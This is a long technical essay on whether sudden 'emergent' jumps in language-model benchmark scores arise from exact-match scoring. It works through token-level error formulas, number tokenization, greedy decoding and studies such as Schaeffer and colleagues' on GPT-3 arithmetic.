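This estimate expresses GPT-3's scores in the formula's terms but does not test the formula, because two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two scores. Extending the same curve to smaller models provides one weak check. It gives scores below 0.6% for every size under 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the scores below 1% that Ganguli and colleagues reported, but many other curves would also pass this check.

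Direct measurements of exponents for particular tasks are scarce. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) compares two low-memory methods of fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a chosen task). For seven models, it fits power laws to the error on downstream tasks as fine-tuning compute grows, with exponents from 0.09 to 0.45. These estimates are very uncertain. For one of the two methods, the 95% interval includes zero for every model. The exponents also describe further training of a fixed model, so they do not show how loss on a sum falls across a family of models of different sizes.

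There is better evidence about the form of the curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits

−ln A = B / C^α

to twelve benchmarks, where C is training compute and B and α are constants for each benchmark. This is our accuracy curve with compute in place of model size. Three of the benchmarks use exact match, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. The models in the main fits all had 20 training tokens per parameter, so by the conversion above the exponent for size would be twice α. Krajewski, Shidani and the other authors, at Apple, chose the form because some of the measured curves bent upwards at low budgets and downwards at high ones. They offer it as an empirical description and say that they have no account of the mechanism behind it.

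Their results also suggest that the exponent depends on both the task and the training data. When they trained on C4, a collection of general web text, instead of a mixture that included mathematics and code, their models stayed at chance on the mathematics and code tasks. A model family trained on few sums may have a much smaller exponent for sums, or a much larger c, than one trained on many.

Hu and colleagues examined the exponent by plotting ln(−ln A) against ln N. They trained two series of models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and sampled up to 100,000 answers per question to measure very low success rates. On three tasks, the points lay close to a straight line, as expected if the exponent is constant. The tasks were writing short programs, working out dates, and naming films from strings of emoji. People often cite the emoji task as an example of an emergent ability.

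Eight further tasks required the model to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. For five of them, the line bent downwards instead, which means the exponent grew with model size. The other three lacked usable measurements for the smallest models. Each task had only 20 questions, so the bends are suggestive at best.

If they are real, they affect the shift result. For any smooth loss curve, the steepness of A at its half-way point depends on how fast the loss is falling at that size. Longer answers reach half-way at larger sizes, so even on a logarithmic axis their curves will rise more steeply than those of short answers where the decline in loss is speeding up, and less steeply where it is slowing down. The curves have the same shape only if the exponent is constant.

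### Too few model sizes

The curve for three-digit addition with a = 0.93 climbs from 10% to 90% as the model grows 27-fold, from about 14 billion parameters to 390 billion. That is quick, but it leaves plenty of room for intermediate scores. The formula gives an idea of what models in the gap between GPT-3's two largest would have scored:

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6.7 | 0.9% |
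| 13 | 8% (measured) |
| 25 | 25% |
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 175 | 80% (measured) |

From 13 billion parameters upwards, the largest gain between adjacent model sizes in this table is 23 points. If we include only the two measured sizes, the gain is 72 points. The figures in between are interpolated, so they can't rule out a real discontinuity.

The problem was worse for outside researchers. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own tests in 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered four model sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest. On our curve, the models would have scored 0%, 0%, 0.9% and 80%.

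A simple rule shows how closely spaced the models need to be. If each model is r times the size of the one before, the average number that land between 10% and 90% accuracy is

3.08 / (a × ln r).

With an exponent of a = 0.93, doubling the model size at each step puts four or five models on the rising part of the curve, where the score is between 10% and 90%. A 26-fold step puts about one there. With an exponent of 2, tenfold steps would miss the rising part about a third of the time, and the score would then go from under 10% to over 90% between one model and the next.

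Spacing can also distort the BIG-bench index of abruptness, which takes into account the order of the models by size but not the gaps between their sizes. For the four public sizes, our curve has an index of about 87. Adding models at 13, 25, 50 and 100 billion parameters lowers the index to 7, although the curve and its end points are the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the effect with small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks' ordinary accuracy rose smoothly with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, an ability seemed to emerge suddenly. They noted that this result looked most like published jumps when they tested few sizes. By contrast, Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* tested models trained at 48 different compute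 budgets, and their overall benchmark scores followed smooth curves.

Wide gaps in size between the tested models hide the intermediate scores, and a small test set rounds the lowest scores down to zero. The gaps can't explain the size of GPT-3's gain, because testing more models in between would not have changed the scores at either end. The choice of scoring rule also doesn't explain why, if the formula holds, loss on the digits of a sum fell so much faster than average loss.

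## Where the simple formula fails: unequal tokens, linked errors and greedy decoding

The formula A = p^L uses a single p and a single L for a whole test. This can make the predicted score too high or too low, depending on what varies, and can hide a change in the shape of the curve of score against model size.

### Hard and easy tokens in the same answer

Suppose an answer has twenty tokens. The model gives eighteen of them a probability of 0.999, because they follow almost automatically from what comes before, and gives the other two 0.5. By the chain rule, the probability of a correct answer is 0.999^18 × 0.5^2, or about 0.25. The simple formula raises the average token probability, 0.949, to the twentieth power and gives 0.35.

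When token probabilities differ, using their average always overestimates their product, because for a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal. For example, 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, but 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.45. Averaging the losses avoids this error for a single answer, since it gives the geometric mean we used earlier.

Unequal tokens also make an answer's length misleading. In the example, the eighteen easy tokens together reduce accuracy by less than 2%, so the answer behaves like one with two tokens. If the two hard tokens each had a probability of only 0.1, the model would still be right about 1% of the time, compared with once in 10^20 attempts if all twenty tokens had that probability. Accuracy on a long answer that is mostly predictable text may therefore not stay near zero for long before it rises.

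The curve can change shape if some tokens improve faster than others. Hu and colleagues gave each token its own constant but assumed one exponent for all of them. Suppose instead that nineteen tokens each have a loss of 0.1 at a billion parameters and improve with an exponent of 1, while the twentieth has a loss of 0.5 and improves with an exponent of 0.25. Exact-match accuracy is then 9% at a billion parameters, 62% at 10 billion, 84% at 100 billion and 91% at a trillion. If all twenty tokens improved at the faster rate, it would be 79% at 10 billion and 98% at 100 billion. The slow token has a modest effect at the start of the rise but causes nearly all of the delay at the end.

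### Hard and easy questions in the same test

Variation between questions instead raises the score above what the formula predicts. If a test has twenty-token answers and p is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, the model gets 82% of the first half right and practically none of the second, so it scores 41%. The formula predicts 1% from the average p of 0.795.

Averaging the losses makes this prediction worse. It gives about 0.005 because it takes the geometric mean of the two halves' accuracies, one of which is nearly zero. No single average is right for both kinds of variation, so the safe procedure is to multiply the token accuracies within each answer first and then average the results over the questions.

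The score also rises more gradually when a test mixes easier and harder questions. With an exponent of 1, the score on equally hard questions climbs from 10% to 90% as the model grows 22-fold. If half the questions instead need a model 100 times larger to reach the same accuracy, the overall score climbs, levels off near 50% and climbs again, and getting from 10% to 90% takes 730-fold growth. If difficulty varied continuously, the score would follow one long slope without levelling off in the middle.

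When we worked out the exponent of 0.93 from GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, we treated all the sums as equally hard. If the sums share one exponent but differ in difficulty, fitting the formula to their average score can only underestimate that exponent, so loss on individual sums would have fallen even faster than the estimate implies.

### Errors that come together

When a model adds numbers, one mistake can make several tokens wrong. The sum of 2748 and 3252 is 6000. The units add up to 10, and the carry raises the tens from 9 to 10, which creates another carry that raises the hundreds from 9 to 10. A model that misses only the carry from the units writes 5990, which has three wrong digits.

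Suppose each digit is one token, and the model handles this carry correctly on 70% of its attempts and makes no other mistakes. Each of the first three digits is then right 70% of the time, and the last is always right. Multiplying these frequencies gives 0.34, but the model gets the sum right 70% of the time because the first three digits are always right or wrong together. If all the tokens of an answer are right or wrong together, A equals p and length has no effect.

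The chain rule gives the correct figure without any adjustment. The first digit is 6 with probability 0.70. Once the model has written the 6, the next two digits must be zeros, because the thousands digit can be 6 only if the carry passed through every column. The factors are therefore 0.70, 1, 1 and 1, and their product is 0.70.

Only errors made after a correct prefix enter the product, so the 9s that follow a wrong 5 don't affect it, although edit distance counts them. p therefore can't be measured by how often digits are wrong in a model's own output. For example, the third digit is wrong in 30% of the answers the model writes by itself, but p for that digit is 1 when the first two digits are correct.

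Under this definition, linked errors become a case of unequal tokens. Most of the difficulty is in the digit that fixes whether the model carries, and the later digits follow from it.

### One answer at a time under greedy decoding

So far the calculations have assumed sampling. Under greedy decoding, the score can jump from 0 to 1 even when every token is equally hard. Suppose a twenty-token answer has one rival token at every position, and the correct token and its rival share all the probability. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the score from 0 to 1, because greedy decoding always picks the more probable token. Under sampling, the same improvement raises the chance of a correct answer from about one in 9 million to one in 160,000, and both would show up as zero on any ordinary test.

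For a single question, then, greedy exact match is discontinuous even though the probabilities change smoothly. The correct tokens usually become the most probable options at different model sizes, and the answer becomes correct when the last of them does. We can call that size the question's crossing point, assuming that every correct token remains the most probable option in larger models.

The score on a whole test is the share of questions whose crossing points the model has passed. As with multiple choice, the averaged curve therefore reflects how the crossing points are distributed, and it can be steep just because the questions are similar.

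Token accuracy, measured with the correct prefix supplied, can replace token probability in the formula only if we also assume that errors fall independently of one another. On that assumption, a model whose top choice is correct at 95% of positions gets 0.95^20, or 36%, of twenty-token answers right under greedy decoding. If the errors instead fill 5% of the answers completely, it gets 95% right, and if every answer has exactly one error, it gets none right. A token accuracy of 95% is therefore compatible with any exact-match score from 0 to 95%.

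Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 at temperatures 0 and 1. Their derivation multiplies probabilities, so it applies directly only at temperature 1. At temperature 0, any agreement with the formula also depends on how the crossing points happen to be spread.

### Digits are not tokens

The value of L is not obvious, because digits and tokens are not the same for GPT-3. Schaeffer and colleagues define L as a number of tokens, but they illustrate it with the digits of a sum and label the lines on their arithmetic graphs by "target string length", from 1 to 5.

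GPT-3's vocabulary splits numbers erratically. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, note that 710 may get its own token when 711 does not. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) gives an example with three consecutive numbers: 2249 splits into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *bpe blues +*, counted the tokens in every number up to 9999, with a space in front of each:

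| Digits | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 95.7% | 2.4% | 2.0 |

A four-digit answer therefore usually has L = 2, not 4. Changing p can't correct for this difference, because extra digits don't all add the same number of tokens. The second digit adds none, and the third adds one only about half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues report that GPT-3's accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each unit of string length. If those units are digits, a constant p per token can't explain the pattern, since one-digit and two-digit answers are both single tokens. Two-digit tokens would have to be harder to get right than one-digit tokens. That is plausible, because the model has more numbers to choose from, but then p varies with length.

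Later models handle numbers more regularly. Singh and Strouse list PaLM, Mistral and the first two Llama generations as using one token per digit. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this preserves each digit's place value but makes sequences longer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so 11831536 becomes 118, 315 and 36. Writing the number as 11,831,536 changes the groups to 11, 831 and 536, with a separate token for each comma.

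Singh and Strouse used the commas to test how the splitting affects addition. They gave GPT-3.5 ninety addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, using greedy decoding and eight solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 75.6% without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. The commas lengthen this eight-digit answer from three tokens to five, so the formula with a fixed p predicts lower accuracy, but accuracy rose.

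Other separators such as # worked about as well as commas, so the gain didn't come from commas being common in written numbers. Extra tokens alone didn't explain it either, since accuracy did not recover when the researchers placed separators so that the digits stayed in threes from the left. Accuracy depended on whether the pieces of the answer lined up with the pieces of the numbers being added.

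They then examined where the errors fell in 1,300 sums. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both. All these answers have seven to nine digits, or three tokens, so two sets of questions with the same L had accuracies more than 85 points apart.

In the longer-answer set, apart from the 0.5% of responses that were malformed or the wrong length, every wrong answer had three correct digits followed by an incorrect fourth. So the first token was always right and the second was nearly always wrong. Neither the number of tokens in the answer (three) nor their average accuracy would have revealed this extreme case of unequal tokens.

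In a comparison that left out the longer-answer problems without commas, the number of carries made no clear difference to GPT-3.5's accuracy, so models may not find sums hard for the same reasons people do. Carrying may still matter where tokens meet. Of the 81 other wrong answers, 77 were off by one, nearly all of them in the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token would arrive at that digit, but the experiment did not establish that missed carries caused the errors.

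### Must long outputs go wrong?

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces a more pessimistic use of the same formula to a 2023 post by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" on long outputs. With a 1% error rate per token, the chance of a fully correct output is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

This argument assumes that a wrong token can't be repaired and that the error rate stays above some fixed level however long the output becomes. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version that makes both assumptions explicit. Suppose that at every step where the output is still acceptable, the model has at least a probability ε of making it unacceptable. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most exp(−εL), even if the errors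 are not independent. With ε at 1% and 100 tokens, this limit is 36.8%, almost the same as LeCun's figure.

Majumdar's definition of "acceptable" can be strict or loose. Under exact match, one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If the score instead accepts any wording with the right meaning, a synonym isn't an error, so the per-token error rate ε can be much smaller for the same model. LeCun's calculation suits a 100-digit sum better than a 100-word explanation, which has many correct versions.

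Arbuzov and colleagues attack the premise of a constant error rate. They divide the tokens of an output into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and context make easy. In our notation, their formula is

A ≈ p_key^k × p_other^(L − k).

They propose that p_other approaches 1 as context accumulates and that k grows more slowly than L. If k grows like the logarithm of L, accuracy falls only as a power of length. If k grows like the square root of L, accuracy falls faster, but still more slowly than LeCun's exponential. If k stops growing, accuracy levels off.

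Dividing the tokens into two groups makes little difference by itself. Suppose 90 tokens in an output of 1,000 are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 910 have an error rate of 0.01%. The two-rate formula gives an accuracy of 37%, and so does applying the average error rate, just under 0.1%, to all 1,000 tokens. When all the error rates are small, the product depends almost entirely on their sum. The result is far better than LeCun's 0.004% only because the average error rate is about a tenth of his. If key tokens remain 9% of the output, accuracy at 10,000 tokens falls to about 0.005%.

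The argument therefore depends on whether k grows more slowly than the output, and the evidence for that is weak. The main measurement Arbuzov and colleagues cite comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. A model's loss on those tokens correlated closely with its performance on long-context tasks (about −0.96), while its loss on the other tokens hardly correlated with it at all. This supports the idea that some tokens matter much more than others. But if that share stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to length, and accuracy again decays exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, and that their predicted decay curves are theoretical rather than fitted to data.

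A token can also be hard to predict without depending on distant context. In a sum, a digit that depends on a carry from the next column is hard for reasons unrelated to distance, and grammar can fill in few of the tokens. The reply is therefore more convincing for long prose than for the exact-match tests where sudden jumps appeared.

A sequel by some of the same researchers, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), defines each error rate as the chance of failing at a decision when all earlier decisions were correct. That matches our definition of p and removes the need to assume independence. The researchers also review experiments that others had cited as evidence of exponential decay, and conclude that accuracy fell mainly with features such as the number of facts or the size of the calculation, not with the number of tokens. They concede that a task stays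 hard if the number of difficult decisions grows with its length.

### When the error rate depends on the length of the task

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the error rate per token to fall as an output gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that it rises on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. They report that a constant error rate fits their measurements poorly, although they give no figures for this. They propose a formula with two adjustable parameters instead.

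Their explanation centres on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts when the model computes the next one. Adding two long numbers requires the model to look at only a few digits at a time. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, the resulting errors can add up as the numbers get longer. The derivation makes four assumptions:

- On a given task, the model behaves like a small, fixed model of the same design whose parameters differ slightly from those of one that never makes mistakes.
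- The internal result at each step is a list of numbers, or vector. The model writes a wrong token when the distance between this vector and the correct one exceeds a threshold.
- The largest error made while writing an answer has q independent components, each following a bell curve centred on zero. The number q reflects how many wrong tokens are plausible rivals.
- The typical size of that largest error grows in proportion to the length of the task.

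The fourth assumption holds if the small errors push in the same direction. If they were unrelated and partly cancelled out, the largest error would grow only as the square root of the length.

Write m for the length of the task, such as the number of digits in each number being added. The assumptions lead to

A = γ(q/2, q/(2rm²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function, γ is its lower incomplete version, and r measures the noise relative to the threshold. A is the probability that the squares of q random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution add up to less than q/(rm²). Since this sum averages q, accuracy drops at around m = 1/√r. For q = 2, the formula reduces to A = 1 − exp(−1/(rm²)).

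The table compares this formula with p^m. It uses q = 4 and a drop near m = 60, close to the values fitted to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on reversing a list. I chose p so that the two formulas agree at m = 60.

| Task length m | Raju and Netrapalli | p^m with p = 0.9914 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 88% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 77% |
| 60 | 59% | 59% |
| 120 | 9% | 35% |
| 240 | 0.7% | 12% |

Under the new formula, short tasks are almost always right and accuracy then collapses quickly. The reason for the plateau is that choosing a definite token wipes out any internal error too small to cross the threshold. For very long tasks, the formula falls as m to the power −q, which is eventually slower than p^m. (The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, which disagrees with the expansion in its own appendix.)

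These results are consistent with the chain rule, but not with the assumption that p stays the same for tasks of different lengths. If each list element is one token, the accuracies in the table correspond to an average error rate of about 0.01% per token at length 30 and 2% at length 120.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering. They used about 200,000 prompts, normally 200 for each length and model, and gave no partial credit. The eight tasks were:

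- reversing a list;
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one value and adding another;
- choosing the elements of a list with the largest sum, with no two of them adjacent;
- listing the first m moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks;
- adding decimal numbers;
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed series of steps;
- adding binary numbers;
- multiplying 7869 by numbers of increasing length.

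The formula matched the measured accuracies well for most task and model combinations, although it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. Based on the fitted values of r, accuracy on list reversal drops near 61 elements for Flash and 141 for Pro. For multiplication, the drop came at about 7 digits for Flash and 11 for Pro.

The researchers also used their explanation to improve a model's accuracy. If errors come from attention to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. They had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that each digit came with a power of x. This moved the drop in accuracy from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash outperformed Pro, which used the ordinary prompt. The result fits their explanation, but the new prompt also changed the method of calculation, which could also have improved accuracy.

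The formula failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition. The authors suspect that Pro switches methods as the numbers get longer, which would violate the first assumption. When they prescribed the steps, its accuracy followed the formula, but the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of rival tokens or directions of error.

A good fit is also weak evidence about the mechanism. A version of the formula in which errors grow with the square root of length, as unrelated errors would, fitted the data equally well on average. The authors preferred proportional growth because it gave smaller values of q that were easier to interpret. Their formula would also be expected to fit better than p^L because it has two adjustable parameters instead of one.

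The experiments varied task length, not model size, but the formula also predicts how accuracy changes with size if r falls as a power of model size and q stays fixed. Because accuracy depends on r and m only through rm², a longer task then shifts the accuracy curve along a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape, just as a longer answer does under p^L.

How steeply accuracy rises would depend on q. To raise accuracy from 10% to 90%, r has to fall 22-fold if q is 2, the same factor as the loss under p^L. It has to fall about sevenfold if q is 4 and less than threefold if q is 14, near the top of the fitted range. Accumulating errors could therefore make accuracy rise much more steeply with model size than p^L alone does. Testing that would require fitting r and q across models that differ only in size.

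## Tests of the explanation on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, using the simpler formula p^L. They gave the four publicly available GPT-3 models (350 million to 175 billion parameters) two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers by both exact match and token edit distance.

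### Arithmetic with four GPT-3 models

The formula led them to three predictions:

- Scoring the answers by edit distance instead of exact match should turn a jump into gradual improvement.
- With enough test questions, even the small models should show an exact-match accuracy above chance, and it should rise smoothly with size.
- Each extra unit of answer length should cut accuracy by a roughly constant factor and add a roughly constant amount to the edit distance.

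They reported that all three held. Accuracy under exact match rose sharply when the answer had four or five digits, while edit distance on the same answers improved smoothly. Since the answers were identical, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two graphs. Even Wei accepts, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another score.

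It is harder to judge how smooth a curve is from four models when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. We can test this with the curve we fitted earlier to GPT-3's three-digit addition, which has an exponent of 0.93, treating each digit as a token. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate edit distance as L × (1 − p), the expected number of wrong tokens. By this estimate, the two smallest models would get about 2.7 of the three digits wrong, no better than guessing. The 6.7-billion-parameter model would get 2.4 wrong and the largest 0.2. The last step would therefore account for 87% of the improvement in edit distance, compared with 99% of the improvement in exact match. Partial credit makes the curve less abrupt, but if loss on the task falls this fast, four models spaced this widely would still show most of the improvement in one step.

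To test the prediction about small models, the researchers generated more questions, but did not state how many. All four models answered some of them correctly, and more often than chance. A model sampling at temperature 1 gives every token a probability above zero, so it will eventually produce any answer, including the correct one. That does not guarantee a score above chance, so the result shows that a score of zero on a small test had hidden some skill.

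The evidence on length is the weakest. As targets grew from one to five digits, accuracy fell approximately geometrically and edit distance grew approximately in proportion to length. But the sum of two four-digit numbers has at least four digits, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain where the shorter targets came from. If they included smaller numbers, a one-digit target meant a problem like 3 plus 4, so difficulty changed along with length. If they scored only the beginning of each answer, some decline was inevitable, because a model can't get the first three digits right without getting the first two right. In either case, the pattern is weak evidence about whether p is constant, especially since GPT-3's tokens don't correspond to digits.

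They describe the agreement with their formula as qualitative, and they report no fitted exponent or measure of error. A stricter test was within reach, because they had both scores for the same answers. If every token has the same p and errors are independent, an average edit distance D implies p = 1 − D/L, and so an accuracy of

A = (1 − D/L)^L.

If four-token answers contain one wrong token on average and errors are independent, exact-match accuracy should be 0.75^4, or about 32%. If errors cluster within answers, as they do when a missed carry spoils several digits, accuracy would be higher. The paper doesn't compare this prediction with measured accuracy, which would have directly tested whether exact-match accuracy is the product of the token accuracies, without assuming anything about how loss falls with model size.

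All these results also concern jumps that other researchers had already found. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when.

### Which scores produced the jumps in BIG-bench

Outsiders could not query most of the other model families, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to the published results of BIG-bench. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should appear under every reasonable score, while one created by the scoring should appear only under some. Using BIG-bench's index of abruptness, they found possible emergent abilities under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores, including exact match, the multiple-choice score and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlap with reference texts. They regarded the index as only suggestive, so they also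 examined emergent abilities labelled by hand. Those appeared under only four scores, two of which, exact match and the multiple-choice score, account for the 92% share mentioned earlier.

The count of 39 may make the pattern look stronger than it is. Several of the scores have names like "gender minority stereotype score" and probably apply to very few tasks, so they have little chance of revealing an emergent ability, whatever their shape. The share of tasks that jump under each score would be a fairer comparison, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't report it. They point out that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, so a jump that appears under only one score is informative. Berti and colleagues accept the general finding but consider the criteria for emergence debatable.

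Only the exact-match share is relevant to the product p^L. In their text, Schaeffer and colleagues give only the combined share for exact match and multiple choice, but multiple choice was the more common of the two, so exact match must account for fewer than half of the labelled cases.

The hand labels don't allow a more precise count. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-bench and the model on which each ability emerged, but not the scores. Some task names, such as "word unscrambling" and "modified arithmetic", suggest written answers, while others could be written or multiple-choice. Another 51 of the 137 entries come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, so multiplying token accuracies over a long answer cannot be the cause of their sudden jumps.

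Wei also assigns 42 of the 67 BIG-bench tasks to PaLM, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not query. They could rescore LaMDA, because its BIG-bench outputs had been published. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they replaced that score with the Brier score, which penalises a model by the squared gap between the probabilities it gives and the correct answer.

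When the correct option and its strongest rival swap shares of 0.34 and 0.36, as in the earlier example, the multiple-choice score rises from 0 to 1, but the correct option's contribution to the Brier penalty falls only from 0.66² (0.436) to 0.64² (0.410). The experiment supports the broader claim that scoring can create a jump, but it tests the multiple-choice cut-off and does not test the exact-match formula, p^L.

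### Scores that give partial credit and still bend

Wei and colleagues pointed out that performance on some written tasks still jumped when measured with BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in their appendix that these scores also change sharply. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1.

BLEU measures the share of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that match a reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, so the whole score is zero if any share is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word answer that matches its reference perfectly but scores zero because it contains no run of four words.

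For longer texts, we can estimate how much this bends the curve. If every token is right with probability p, independently of the rest, about p² of the pairs match, p³ of the triples and p⁴ of the runs of four. The geometric mean is then

(p × p² × p³ × p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5.

As per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this BLEU score rises from 18% to 77%, while exact match on a twenty-token answer rises from about 0.0001% to 12%. BLEU can therefore exaggerate progress on short answers, where runs of four matching words are rare or impossible, but it distorts progress on long answers much less than exact match does. A sharp rise in BLEU on long answers would need some other cause, such as a fast fall in loss.

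### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create emergent abilities in image tasks, which they chose because, as far as they knew, no one had seen abrupt transitions in vision models. In all three experiments, they kept the networks fixed and changed the scoring method.

The simplest test is the experiment with handwritten digits described earlier, which gave credit only when all K images in a group were classified correctly. It used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the MNIST collection of digits. The paper's text describes groups of one to five images, but its graph of the jump uses groups of six, eight and ten. With groups of ten, networks that classify 60%, 90% and 98% of single images correctly would score 0.6%, 35% and 82%.

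Another test used transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Single-image accuracy rose steadily, but an ability seemed to emerge when the scoring required three correct classifications at once.

The remaining experiment used a cut-off instead of a product. It tested autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. As the researchers widened the compressed layer, the average error on small colour photographs fell smoothly. They then counted only the images whose error was below a fixed limit. For particular limits, such as 0.003 or 0.004, the count rose sharply as the layer widened.

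Probability almost guaranteed the result of the MNIST experiment. If the images in a group are drawn independently, the chance of classifying all K correctly is the single-image accuracy raised to the power K, even when some images are harder than others. But the tokens in the answer to a sum all come from one question, so their errors can be linked, and the formula isn't guaranteed to hold. The experiment proves that a scoring rule is enough to create an apparent threshold, but not that it created the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, where loss on the answers may also have been falling unusually fast. The researchers also chose the group sizes and error limits, and some other choices would have given a gentler curve.

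### Slips in the paper and a softer conclusion

The final version of the paper, published in the NeurIPS proceedings, contains several mistakes, most of them in the appendix with the derivations of how each score behaves.

The appendix defines ε as the probability that a token is wrong, but then gives the expected edit distance as L × (1 − ε), which is the expected number of correct tokens. For a five-token answer with a per-token error rate of 10%, this formula gives 4.5 errors instead of 0.5. The accuracy formula a few lines later, (1 − ε)^L, uses ε correctly.

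The appendix contains a similar confusion about resolution, the smallest non-zero score that a test can register. A test with 2,000 five-token answers contains 10,000 tokens, so it can measure token error rates in steps of 0.01%. The appendix uses the same steps for exact-match accuracy. But exact match scores each answer as a whole, so its steps are 0.05%. The appendix therefore makes exact-match scores look more fine-grained than they are, which understates a problem the researchers wanted to point out.

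They also assume that the edit distance is at least the number of positions where the output differs from the target, but it can be smaller. If the target is 1234 and the model writes 2345, all four positions differ, but one insertion and one deletion correct the output.

The main text has the right formula for edit distance and the right resolution for exact match, so these slips do not undermine the measurements. The discussion contains another mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, score and model family that some would look emergent by chance. They multiply 220 tasks by 40 scores and 10 families and get about a million, but the product is 88,000. Even that is too high, because most tasks do not use all the scores. The warning still applies, since 88,000 combinations would allow for many flukes.

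The assumption that errors are independent, which the paper admits is false, matters more than any of these slips. The paper's defence is that the resulting curves qualitatively match published ones. That is enough to show that smooth progress can look sudden, but not that p^L gives the right accuracy for a particular model and task.

In their published conclusion, they call the choice of score "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", rather than "likely wholly responsible", as they had earlier claimed. They add that nothing in the paper implies that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

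### Nine models and 23 questions

Alpay and Alakkad tried to observe the effect in newer models. They gave 23 questions to nine models, which came from five laboratories according to their results table but six according to their text. They left out the strongest models at the time because those answered every question correctly. Every model used greedy decoding and had a generous allowance for reasoning.

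The questions came from three families:

- Twelve linear questions in modular arithmetic asked whether a set of examples settled the answer to a new problem. The model had to back up its verdict with a calculation or a counterexample.
- Six threshold questions gave a formula that rises gradually towards 1. The model had to find the smallest whole number at which the formula reaches a given level, and the size of the last step. For 1 − 1/n and a level of 0.9, the answers are 10 and about 0.011.
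- Five prompt questions asked whether adding a statement to a prompt preserved all earlier conclusions.

Under exact match, a threshold answer counts only if both numbers are right. The graded score gives half a point for one correct number. The table shows the exact scores for each family and both totals:

| Model | Linear (of 12) | Threshold (of 6) | Prompt (of 5) | Exact total | Graded total |
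|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 22.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 13.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |

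Eight models got no threshold question fully right, and Qwen3 14B got all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this jump to exact-match scoring because, they say, the graded score "rises gradually through the panel". Before the jump, they report graded scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. These must be points out of six, because a model with full marks on the graded score would also have full marks on the exact score. Qwen3 14B then scores 6 out of 6, so the graded score also jumps, from at most 17% to 100%.

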